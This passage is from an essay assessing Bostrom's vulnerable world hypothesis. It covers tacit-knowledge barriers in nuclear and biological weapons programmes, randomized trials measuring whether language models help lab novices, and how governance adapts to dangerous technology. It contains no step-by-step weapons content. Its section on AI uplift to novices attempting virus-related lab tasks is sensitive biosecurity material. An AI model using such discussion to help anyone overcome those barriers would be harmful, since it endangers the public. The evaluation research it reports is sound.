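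Physics Today's *learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The definition covers two kinds of knowledge. Some is unwritten only because nobody has bothered to write it down, or because the people who have it prefer not to share it, and that could change at any time. The other kind is manual and visual skill, and only this looks like a lasting barrier, because each person has to acquire it through practice.

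### How people could uninvent the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995, reprinted in MacKenzie's 1996 *Knowing Machines*) asked how much the design of nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and Livermore, about unclassified matters. They also examined the history of the Manhattan Project and how other countries later built the bomb.

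The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected designing the bomb to be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought that once there was enough plutonium, the rest would be obvious. The first plan for the laboratory called for 18 scientists, 20 assistants, and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had assumed would be simple.

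Designers who spoke to MacKenzie and Spinardi half a century later still relied on personal judgement. They had computer programs of up to a million lines by then, but insisted that these could not replace experience, and only a few dozen people in the United States were fully experienced. Some recalled that during a three-year pause in testing that began in 1958, staff came to trust their calculations more, especially younger staff whose senior colleagues had left. A later test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons.

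The strongest evidence is how long other countries took to copy the atomic bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet agents a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Soviet scientists set out to copy it with Stalin's full support and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, though several British scientists had worked on the original. If written instructions are enough, copying should be much quicker than inventing. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country ruined by war, but it is hard to attribute all of the delay to that.

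MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that people could, in a sense, uninvent nuclear weapons, because the skill of making them, or tacit knowledge, would die with the people who have it, even though the physics would survive in textbooks. If nobody designed or built a bomb for about two generations, a government with all the old documents would still have to repeat much of the original work. They compare tacit knowledge to friction, since having to relearn it would slow that government down and give other countries time to notice. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) develops the idea by treating disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, skills and institutions.

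This is a real objection to Bostrom's remark that "we cannot un-invent". People could lose the ability to make a weapon without forgetting the science behind it. But MacKenzie and Spinardi concede a lot. Anyone who started again would know that a bomb was possible, and that knowledge matters. The Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a top priority only after the Americans had shown that the bomb worked. Engineers from civil nuclear power would have many of the necessary skills. There might also be a simpler way to build a crude weapon. Ted Taylor, the designer whose hint set Peter Zimmerman to work, once argued that a small group could make one with ordinary equipment if it could get the nuclear material, though as far as anyone knows, nobody has tried. Teller dismissed the idea as a myth, and Taylor later put his name to a more cautious assessment that stressed how much experience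 the work would require.

So uninvention in this sense is a long interruption that a determined government could end. It is also possible only for weapons that are hard to make. If any student could build a bomb from a written description, later generations would have no special skill to lose. Bostrom's remark is therefore stronger for the easily made weapons in his thought experiment than for the nuclear weapons that exist.

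### Money and published science were not enough

Biological weapons are a more important test, because the equipment and materials have many peaceful uses and are much easier to obtain than plutonium. Bostrom's example of a possible black ball is a set of home biology tools that would let "anybody with basic training in biology" kill millions. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former weapons scientists, think such forecasts leave out most of what determines whether a weapons project succeeds.

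Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) criticizes the assumption that biological weapons will spread as biotechnology does. Vogel discusses scientists at Stony Brook who announced in 2002 that they had made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and mail-order DNA. Many commentators took this as proof that almost anyone could now make a virus. Vogel talked to the scientists and found that the work had depended on a laboratory skill that their group had practised for years and that experienced scientists elsewhere had trouble reproducing.

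Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), compares the large American and Soviet programmes with the smaller ones of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that organization mattered more than money or access to published science. Teams did well when they stayed together for years, shared their failures and had managers who understood the work. Secrecy made all of this harder, because a government that hides a programme usually splits it into separate groups that cannot learn from one another. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. Yet when it transferred one weapon from the institute that had developed it to a factory in Kazakhstan, the factory needed several more years to make it work, even with written procedures and experienced colleagues who had moved there.

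Aum Shinrikyo had the kind of motive that Bostrom's argument requires. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied an apocalyptic war, and the cult was very wealthy and had several members with scientific degrees. From 1990 it repeatedly tried to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have died from them. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, which Bostrom cites. They found that Asahara gave important work to people he trusted, whether or not they had the right training, and that the head of the biological programme had studied a different branch of biology. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, killing eight people with nerve gas in Matsumoto in 1994 and thirteen on the Tokyo underground in 1995, but its factory never produced the gas on the planned scale.

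Lack of tacit knowledge probably explains only part of this failure. Scientists who later tested bacteria from one of the cult's attacks identified a harmless strain used in vaccines, which manual skill could not have made dangerous. Using it looks more like a factual mistake, which better advice might have prevented. Danzig and colleagues did not find Aum's record very reassuring either, and compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty.

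The state programmes are an imperfect guide to terrorism too. Armies want weapons that they can store, transport and rely on, while a terrorist may accept something much cruder. Tacit knowledge also offers no protection against the people who have it. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a government scientist who had worked with anthrax for decades and acted alone. Some scientists dispute that conclusion, but if it is right, one person could carry out the attack because a public institution had spent years training him. The need for tacit knowledge keeps the group of capable people small, and the devastation claim then depends on whether any of them belongs to the apocalyptic residual.

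### How much a stipulation can answer

Defenders have a quick reply to all these cases. The easy nukes scenario is defined as one in which anyone can make the bomb, so anyone who objects that real bombs require skilled engineers is changing the scenario.

This is a good reply to a critic who thinks an easy weapon is impossible in principle because every technology depends on skills and institutions. One coherent example is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. The story also makes it plausible that disaster would follow if such a weapon existed. But it doesn't show how likely such a weapon is. The history of weapons programmes is evidence about that, and so far developing a weapon of mass destruction has always required an organization with many skilled people. The next one may be different, but anyone who expects so should give a reason rather than stipulate it.

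The reply also doesn't apply when Bostrom turns from imaginary weapons to real prospects. He says synthetic biology could produce a discovery that "suddenly democratizes mass destruction", which is a forecast about what will be easy. He also writes that if five semi-skilled people could make the pathogen he imagines in a year, civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. He cites Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda as groups that would likely have used such a weapon.

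Aum is good evidence that the motive exists. Its failure is weaker evidence against the rest of the scenario, even though the cult had more people, money and time than Bostrom's five. A defender can correctly answer that the task Aum attempted was not "moderately easy" under Bostrom's definition, because a task that defeats a rich and determined group is harder than the one he describes. No historical failure can therefore count against the scenario, but only because the definition leaves open whether any real task fits it.

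Critics are right that how easy a weapon is to build depends on both the technology and the society, even in the "easy nukes" scenario. Glass, metal and batteries are easy to get because factories make them, and a medieval village with perfect instructions could not have built the bomb. But this doesn't help the critics much, because the devastation claim requires only that the weapon be easy to build in a society like the present one, and hardly anyone would give up glass and electricity to make it difficult.

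Defenders have a better reply, that barriers of tacit knowledge can fall as tools become standardized. In the 1850s a photographer had to coat a glass plate by hand, expose it while it was wet and develop it within minutes. In 1888 Kodak began selling a camera loaded with film under the slogan "You press the button, we do the rest". Photography still required as much chemistry, but Kodak handled it, so customers no longer needed to know how.

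MacKenzie and Spinardi considered this reply and thought the case of Iraq counted against it. From the mid-1970s Iraq spent heavily on a nuclear programme, buying relevant computer programs as well as specialized equipment from companies in at least seven countries. By 1991 it still had no bomb, mainly because of a "lack of skilled personnel", according to one assessment. Israel had also bombed its reactor in 1981, which forced Iraq onto a more difficult route. The case shows that buying tools is not enough when using them takes skill. Some tools, such as the Kodak camera, did not require skill, and it is hard to know in advance which kind biology will produce.

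Tacit knowledge is weakest as a barrier when a technology consists entirely of information. In April 2017 a group of hackers published a tool that an American intelligence agency had developed for breaking into computers. A month later other attackers used it in a program called WannaCry, which copied itself around the world and disrupted British hospitals. Reusing the tool took much less than the rare expertise needed to write it.

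### Trials with novices

Language models might lower tacit barriers by giving a beginner the advice an experienced colleague would give. They clearly help with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with access to models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of questions relevant to biosecurity. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure. But a feasible procedure is still a set of written instructions, and the argument about tacit knowledge is that people often fail even with good instructions.

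*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of this in a real laboratory, a randomized trial of 153 people from around Boston with almost no laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that represent the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory but no technical instruction, and the people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

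Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it, so AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome. People with AI tended to get further, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the task of keeping cells alive, 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

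So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, though it is better evidence about whether there was a large one. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group (about 21 people) and 12 per cent of the other group (about nine) would complete the core tasks. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the small effect surprised many experts.

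Some results support the idea that tacit knowledge is a barrier. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. Participants with AI also became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. But other results count against such a barrier. The researchers had expected keeping cells alive to be hard because biologists usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the people with neither a mentor nor AI managed it. Nine of the 153 novices, about 6 per cent, completed all three core tasks without a teacher. That is a low rate for a training course, but Bostrom's argument is about a small minority, and a barrier that stops 94 per cent of beginners would still let many people through.

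The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do each task without using the product of the previous one. In a real project, someone would have to obtain everything and make all the stages work together, so the result does not show that 6 per cent of beginners could make a dangerous virus.

This difference matters because failures compound. If a project has ten steps and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of success, the whole project succeeds about 0.6 per cent of the time. With an 80 per cent chance per step, that rises to about 11 per cent, and with 90 per cent, to about 35 per cent. Real steps are not independent, and people can repeat the ones that fail. Still, the arithmetic shows how a tacit barrier could seem effective for years while tools improved and then stop working quite quickly. It is also a reason to take modest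 gains on single steps seriously, even when they barely affect how many people finish.

The other laboratory trial is much smaller. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the trial is weak evidence of how people would do alone. An early version of the study showed a weakness in the AI's advice, which often included pressing a red button on machines that had none.

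That was a mistake about the equipment, not a failure to teach a manual skill, and similar mistakes may explain much of the result in Boston. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalyze the participants' conversations with the models. The models of mid-2025 often gave wrong advice, including about which materials and methods to use, and models from 2026 were much more accurate. A lack of tacit knowledge was therefore not the only obstacle. Some novices failed because their explicit instructions were wrong, and that problem is already shrinking.

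For the skills that remain, the evidence is mixed. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) said that AI could help to draft parts of a procedure but could not replace their intuition or their familiarity with their own laboratory. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT with a similar finding. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still counts limited tacit knowledge as a significant barrier for non-experts, but cites an analysis according to which the barrier is overstated. Researchers are also trying to put more tacit knowledge into words. In an experiment in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), novice tutors answered students' mistakes after reading a language model's account of how expert tutors do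 it. Tutoring is a favourable case because it takes place in words. Success there would not show that a model could teach someone to judge by eye whether cells are healthy.

The Boston trial is good evidence that a barrier existed for most beginners in the summer of 2025, but weak evidence that it will last, since the models have improved a lot since then. Repeating it with current models, and with cameras that give the model video of the work, would show how much of the barrier was bad advice and how much was skill. It would still leave out the problems that Ouagrham-Gormley considers most important, because the participants worked alone in a laboratory someone else had organized. They never had to hide from the police, keep a team together or persuade a paranoid leader to hire the right person. AI models may not help much with these problems, but if they eventually let one person do a whole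 team's work, that person will not need an organization.

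## The objection that governance is held fixed while technology changes

If AI models ever let one person do the work of a whole weapons team, governments would probably see it coming and respond, perhaps by licensing suppliers, inspecting laboratories or restricting the models. Critics think Bostrom makes too little allowance for such responses. In his argument, technology keeps advancing while the three features of the semi-anarchic default condition (weak policing, weak global governance and a wide range of human motives) stay roughly as they are now. Yet all three have changed along with technology for centuries.

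In Bostrom's easy nukes story, the American government closes physics departments and later confiscates glass, so the objection that he holds governance fixed isn't quite fair. But he has governments fail, or act only after several cities have been destroyed, and a critic can ask why he expects so little of them.

Some institutions have kept up with new technology quite well. In the 1850s, clerks at many European borders had to write out telegrams and carry them across because neighbouring countries' networks did not connect. In 1865, twenty states founded the International Telegraph Union to agree on common rules, and it still exists as a United Nations agency. The telegraph gave governments a reason to create the Union, whose rules then influenced the telegraph systems they built.

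Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard University, calls this kind of mutual influence "co-production". In *States of Knowledge* (2004), she argues that people make their knowledge and machines at the same time as they make their laws and institutions, so neither is the fixed cause of the other. If she is right, nobody can work out what a new weapon would do by imagining it in an otherwise unchanged world. But Jasanoff offers co-production as an idiom for describing events, not as a theory that predicts them. Someone who accepts it should expect institutions to change when a dangerous technology arrives, but it doesn't by itself give them reason to expect that the change will be an improvement or come in time.

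### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. The problem had the structure of a Type-2b vulnerability, since millions of people each did a little damage for a small convenience. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same, but other uses kept growing.

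In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which made it expensive to stay out. Poorer members had ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members decided to phase out CFCs altogether and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

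The treaty and the technology changed together, much as Jasanoff would expect. DuPont, the largest producer, had largely given up looking for substitutes in the early 1980s because nobody would pay more for them. The prospect of regulation made substitutes worth developing, and once they existed, governments could tighten the treaty at less cost. In 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without the treaty, and two-thirds of its ozone layer was gone by 2065. Scientists expect the actual ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the globe and about 2066 over Antarctica.

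In a footnote, Bostrom accepts that the world dealt with ozone depletion successfully, and contrasts it with the much weaker response to global warming. Ozone is the critics' best case. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol without a world government forcing them to, it worked without constant surveillance of private citizens, and a few cheats could not ruin the result. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell again. Taking several years to catch an offender is tolerable when the damage builds up slowly, but it would not be if the offence were releasing a pathogen.

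The circumstances were also favourable. Few companies made CFCs, substitutes were affordable, and the countries that produced most of the gas had reason to fear the damage. Even so, governments took thirteen years to agree a treaty after the first scientific warning. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry might instead have used bromine compounds, which destroy ozone far more efficiently. That could have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere in the 1970s, before anyone understood the chemistry. He concluded that humanity had been "extremely lucky". Bostrom imagines a similar case in which industry uses far more CFCs, which are also powerful greenhouse gases, and the effect on the climate is severe but delayed.

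### Nuclear weapons

Institutions adapted only in part to nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s. Sixty years later, nine countries do. Governments set up an agency to inspect civil reactors, and most of them promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 never to acquire a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Americans began fitting many of their weapons with coded locks. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from 70,000 warheads to about 12,000.

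Bostrom gives more weight to what governments failed to do. Everyone accepted that the danger was real, and both superpowers could have greatly reduced it, and saved a lot of money, by getting rid of most of their weapons. He estimates that the world has instead spent well over ten trillion dollars on the ability to destroy itself. Decades of effort have produced only limited disarmament, and New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026.

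The bomb also changed the governments that owned it. Cremer and Kemp describe how the American government used the threat of nuclear war to justify unprecedented military secrecy, and gave the president alone the power to launch an attack. They cite the scholar Elaine Scarry, who calls the result a "thermonuclear monarchy". In their view, these reforms made the country less democratic and not necessarily safer. This is a good example of co-production, but it isn't reassuring, because the institutions that adapted fastest were the ones that made the weapon ready for use.

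Both sides can cite this history because governments were fairly good at stopping the bomb from spreading, but bad at giving it up once they had it. Their success in limiting its spread also depended on the technology, since inspectors can track plutonium and enriched uranium far more easily than they could track glass.

### Police, treaties and motives

Each feature of the default condition depends on things people could change. Policing, for example, depends on whether citizens trust the state enough to report a relative, as well as on equipment. The FBI spent seventeen years looking for the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, who posted bombs to scientists and businessmen. It found him in 1996 because his brother recognized his ideas and style in a published manifesto and went to the authorities. Bostrom doesn't treat policing as fixed either. He thinks states are quickly becoming more able to monitor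 their citizens, at least in the physical world. Encryption makes the outlook less clear in the digital world.

Bostrom sees much less of a trend towards effective global governance, which he thinks is weakest where states believe that vital security interests are at stake. But governments decide which interests are vital, and they sometimes change their minds. Until the 1980s, Argentina and Brazil each pursued nuclear technology partly out of concern about the other. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities. The physics of nuclear weapons had not changed, but both countries had returned to civilian rule and no longer saw each other as a likely enemy.

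Ćirković attacks the feature concerning motives when he argues that regimes and ideologies produce fanatics. Bostrom's own account of easy nukes also makes motives partly social. He says that after one attack, destroying a city would become a "culturally salient affordance", meaning something everybody knows a person can do. If that is right, the number of dangerous people in the apocalyptic residual would grow after each well-publicized attack rather than stay fixed.

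Aircraft hijacking shows all three features changing at once. Hijackers seized more than a hundred American airliners between 1968 and 1972, and they copied one another. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in ransom, and over a dozen people tried something similar the following year. Airlines had resisted searching passengers because of the cost and delay. In January 1973 the American government required them to search every passenger, and in February Cuba, where many hijackers wanted to go, agreed to prosecute them or send them back. Hijackings in the United States then almost stopped.

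Two hostile governments, the police and the imitators all changed their behaviour within a few months. This supports the critics, but the change came only after five years and more than a hundred incidents, a delay that a society can tolerate when the incidents are hijackings.

### How many people would attack

Bostrom's figure of one undeterrable person in a million, which he treats as a minimum, gives 8,200 people in a world of 8.2 billion. Suppose that 1 per cent of them gain the capability, and that half of those who gain it succeed:

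8,200 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 41 attacks

The first number depends on whatever leads people to violence, including ideology, untreated delusions and the example of earlier attackers. The second depends on education, on who sells equipment to whom, and on the tacit knowledge that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. The third depends on police, informers and luck. None of them depends on the technology alone, though it strongly affects the last two. With easy nukes, nearly everyone could gain the capability, and if half still succeeded, there would be about 4,100 attacks. If social changes halved all three of the original inputs, there would be about five.

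Nobody has measured the one-in-a-million figure, but it is not absurd. A critic might say that it must be too high, because people already have easy ways to commit massacres and seldom do. Hundreds of millions of people can drive, for example, and in Nice in 2016 one man with a hired lorry killed 86 people. But the figure implies a total of 8,200 people worldwide, and if each of them acted once in fifty years of adult life, there would be about 160 attacks a year. That is not obviously more than the number of massacres that individuals and small groups already attempt.

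Whether 41 attacks would devastate civilization depends on how much harm each one does. To reach Bostrom's threshold for deaths, each would have to kill about 30 million people on average. Forty-one bombs that killed a million people each would fall far short, unless the resulting economic collapse met his other criterion. If the attacks were spread over fifty years, they would average more than a year apart, and governments would respond in the meantime. A single attack with a pathogen that spreads around the world might be enough.

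For this reason Bostrom expects little from efforts to reduce the number of dangerous people. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive a future black ball will be, so the number of willing people needed to cause devastation could be one, ten or a thousand, and each tenfold range is about equally likely. On that assumption the risk grows with the logarithm of the residual, so halving the residual from 8,200 people to 4,100 lowers the risk by about 8 per cent.

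The same arithmetic gives the critics more support if society changes a great deal. Reducing the residual a hundredfold, to 82 people, would cut the risk by about half. Bostrom doubts that anything short of re-engineering human nature could do this. He may be right if only motives change, but if the number of willing people and the share of them who gain the capability each fell tenfold, the number of capable attackers would also fall a hundredfold. He accepts a limited version of this point, since a new technology may at first be usable only by specialists in a particular type of laboratory, and screening them could delay the danger by several years.

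### Whether a response would come in time

In his main reply to the whole objection, Bostrom doubts that governments respond to danger fast enough, though he does not deny that they respond. To reach an international agreement, people have to explain why it is needed, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up bodies to carry them out. A few reluctant governments can delay this for decades, and by the time one of them agrees, another may have changed its mind. The warning, however, could be very short. Bostrom imagines a good laboratory publishing a paper one week and a blogger explaining the next week how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction, which might leave governments only days or hours to act. The warning could even come too late to be useful if people deny the danger, or if nobody can explain it publicly without telling attackers what to do.

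A simple model makes the argument easier to judge. Suppose that once a dangerous technology arrives, there is a constant yearly hazard *h* that someone uses it to devastate civilization. This lasts until governance responds, *L* years later, and then the danger ends. The chance of surviving until the response is

e^(−*hL*)

With a hazard of 0.2 a year, the chance of surviving is about 82 per cent if the response takes one year and 37 per cent if it takes five. The table also includes a lower hazard, a higher one, and a lag of thirteen years, the time between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal Protocol.

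| Yearly hazard | One-year lag | Five-year lag | Thirteen-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98% | 90% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 7% |
| 2 | 14% | less than 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

The chance of survival depends only on the hazard multiplied by the time the world takes to respond. A slow government can therefore cope with a slow danger, and the history of ozone is mostly evidence about slow dangers. If the hazard is 0.2 per year, the world would have to respond in about six months to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and no major arms treaty has come that quickly.

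The model's assumption that governments do nothing until they solve the problem is too pessimistic, since in practice they usually start with small measures. Suppose the hazard begins at 0.2 a year and halves every year as these measures accumulate. The total hazard over all future time is then only about 0.29, and the chance of never suffering the disaster is 75 per cent. If the hazard halves every five years instead, the chance is 24 per cent. A partial response that starts at once can therefore do more good than a complete one that arrives after five years.

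Governments can also start responding before a technology exists. Scientists warned about mirror bacteria when they thought anyone was at least a decade from making one. If people can recognize a black ball ten years ahead, governments that need eight years to respond will be ready in time. Bostrom's case is strongest for discoveries that surprise everyone, as nuclear fission would have surprised someone living in 1900, and weaker for capabilities that researchers approach step by step in public. He also allows that civilization may gradually be getting better at handling dangerous inventions. He says this would be a reason to delay the riskiest ones, which makes sense only if governance is not fixed.

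### Economic models in which safety responds to risk

Some economists have built models in which society chooses how much to spend on safety as technology advances. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster, a much higher threshold than Bostrom's. They start with a world in which risk depends only on the level of technology. People survive in the long run only if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero, so halting technological progress does not help. They note that if something kept returning the world to its condition in 1924, people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the last century repeatedly.

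They then add a planner who can give up consumption for the sake of safety. Let *A* be the level of technology, which grows at a steady rate, and let *x* be the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. Consumption is *Ax*, and the yearly risk of catastrophe is

δ = *kA*^α*x*^β

where *k* is a constant. Better technology raises the risk, and lowering *x*, by banning a dangerous process or paying for disease monitoring, reduces it. They assume that β is greater than α, so that a society could always reduce risk by keeping its consumption level and spending all further growth on safety.

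At first people are poor, so extra consumption is worth a lot to them and the planner sacrifices none of it for safety. Risk rises as technology advances. Later, people are rich enough that more consumption adds little, and they have more to lose, so the planner spends heavily on safety and risk falls. Risk therefore follows a hump-shaped curve, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve economists have proposed for pollution. Risk falls fast enough to make long-run survival possible only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly (γ > 1 in their notation), a condition they consider realistic.

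In the paper's illustration, the present risk is 0.1 per cent a year and the model starts in 1949. The planner then begins making sacrifices around 2049, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely from today. If the planner never makes any sacrifices, then with the same numbers the risk grows by 2 per cent a year, the chance of surviving the next two hundred years is about 7 per cent, and disaster is eventually certain. This shows the critics' objection in numbers, since someone who holds policy fixed while technology grows will predict disaster even in a world where the real odds of survival are fairly good.

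The 65 per cent should not be taken as a forecast. It depends on parameters that Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose partly to make the graph clear, and they admit it is odd that the planner makes no effort until a certain date and then a great deal. The assumption that β exceeds α also matters. If instead risk grows faster with technology than safety spending can reduce it, people can avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero. *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner's early draft of the work, similarly found that under some conditions it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe. A defender of the vulnerable world hypothesis could say that a black ball is the sort of technology for which the assumption fails.

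*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) also considers a model closer to Bostrom's urn, in which the danger comes from introducing new technologies rather than from having them. Risk can still rise and then fall, but faster progress may now make survival either more or less likely. In the simplest case, with no safety policy, each new technology carries the same risk however quickly people develop it, so only stopping helps, not slowing down. In a revised version, the paper concludes that if some risky technology already exists, the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

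Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks the narrower question of when a society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. In the version that Markus Academy (2023) summarizes, a planner compares the value of life with AI, if people survive it, with the value of life without AI. The planner shuts AI down if the risk of extinction is above one minus the value of life without AI divided by the value of life with it. If life with AI would be worth a quarter more, for example, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 1/1.25, or 20 per cent. The threshold is lower for people who already have good lives, who dislike risk or whose economy would grow well without AI. It is much higher if AI would also help people live longer. Even a planner who responds to risk as well as anyone could may therefore choose to run a large risk of extinction.

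All these models have a single planner who knows the risks and acts for everyone. This is a large concession to the critics, because a world with such a planner has no problem of global governance and has already left the part of Bostrom's default condition that worries him most. The models are good evidence that richer people should want more safety, but much weaker evidence that two hundred rival governments will supply it. A commenter made this point in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, arguing that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich people become. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could reverse their results, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on these risks even by conventional standards.

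### What counts as a sufficient exit

The word "sufficiently" in Bostrom's "unless" clause can make the hypothesis impossible to refute. Suppose a dangerous technology appears and governments agree on some controls. If nothing terrible happens, a defender can say that the controls were a sufficient exit from the "semi-anarchic default condition". If the controls fail and a billion people die, the defender can say that they were insufficient. The hypothesis then amounts only to the statement that disaster is likely unless something prevents it.

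Bostrom invites this reading when he defines stabilization. He says the world is stabilized against a vulnerability if it exits the default condition in a way that prevents a catastrophe, and that the changes required depend on the vulnerability. This is reasonable practical advice, since a treaty might be enough for one danger and useless against another. But it is a poor definition for testing the hypothesis, because nobody can tell whether an exit was sufficient until they know whether a catastrophe followed.

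Bostrom's looser statement of the hypothesis is better in this respect. He writes that civilization will almost certainly be destroyed unless it adopts "quite extraordinary and historically unprecedented degrees" of policing or global governance, and historians can judge whether a measure is unprecedented without knowing whether it worked. The Montreal Protocol was unusually successful, but it was an ordinary treaty that governments negotiated, joined voluntarily and enforced mainly through trade restrictions. By this standard, the world dealt with ozone depletion without leaving the default condition.

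A defender can reply that ozone depletion was therefore never a black ball. That is consistent, but it gives defenders a second way to avoid refutation. If a black ball is whatever destroys civilization by default, then any technology that ordinary institutions manage to control was by definition gray. To make a real prediction, a defender has to describe both the technology and the state of governance before knowing the result.

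Bostrom's example of a deadly pathogen that five semi-skilled people could make in a year is nearly specific enough to test. Suppose biologists agreed that such a project had become possible, and policing and treaties were no stronger than they are today. If the yearly hazard were 0.2, as in the simple model above, the chance of avoiding disaster for fifteen years would be about 5 per cent. Fifteen years without disaster would then be strong evidence that the devastation claim was wrong about that technology. They would not refute the whole hypothesis, which requires only that some attainable set of capabilities be this dangerous, and a defender could point to a more dangerous set.

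Nobody would choose to run that test, but researchers could try the same reasoning on smaller harms, such as attacks with cheap drones or leaked hacking tools. They could estimate how many people are able and willing to attack, predict how many attacks there will be if policing stays the same, and then count the attacks and record any changes in policing. If the predictions were regularly far too high because people adapted in ways nobody had written down, Bostrom's method would need a correction for adaptation, and the critics would have a rough idea of how large it should be.

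## The defence that the hypothesis is a conditional claim about possible technologies

Defenders of the hypothesis could make a large allowance for society's ability to adapt without giving up anything Bostrom asserts. An engineer who says that a bridge would collapse under a forty-tonne lorry is not predicting that it will collapse, since the council may put up a barrier or no such lorry may ever cross it. Nor does the engineer's claim imply that traffic is beyond human control. Defenders can say that Bostrom is likewise describing what would follow if development continued while policing and global governance stayed weak, without predicting that either condition will hold. Anyone who expects governments to respond in time can agree with him, so critics who complain that he underestimates society have misread him.

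This is a good defence, but how much it protects depends on what "if" means and on how much of the claim it covers.

### Three readings of "if"

Philosophers still disagree about what "if" means. The main theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* include a truth-functional one, which treats "if" as the material conditional, and a suppositional one, which interprets it in terms of probability.

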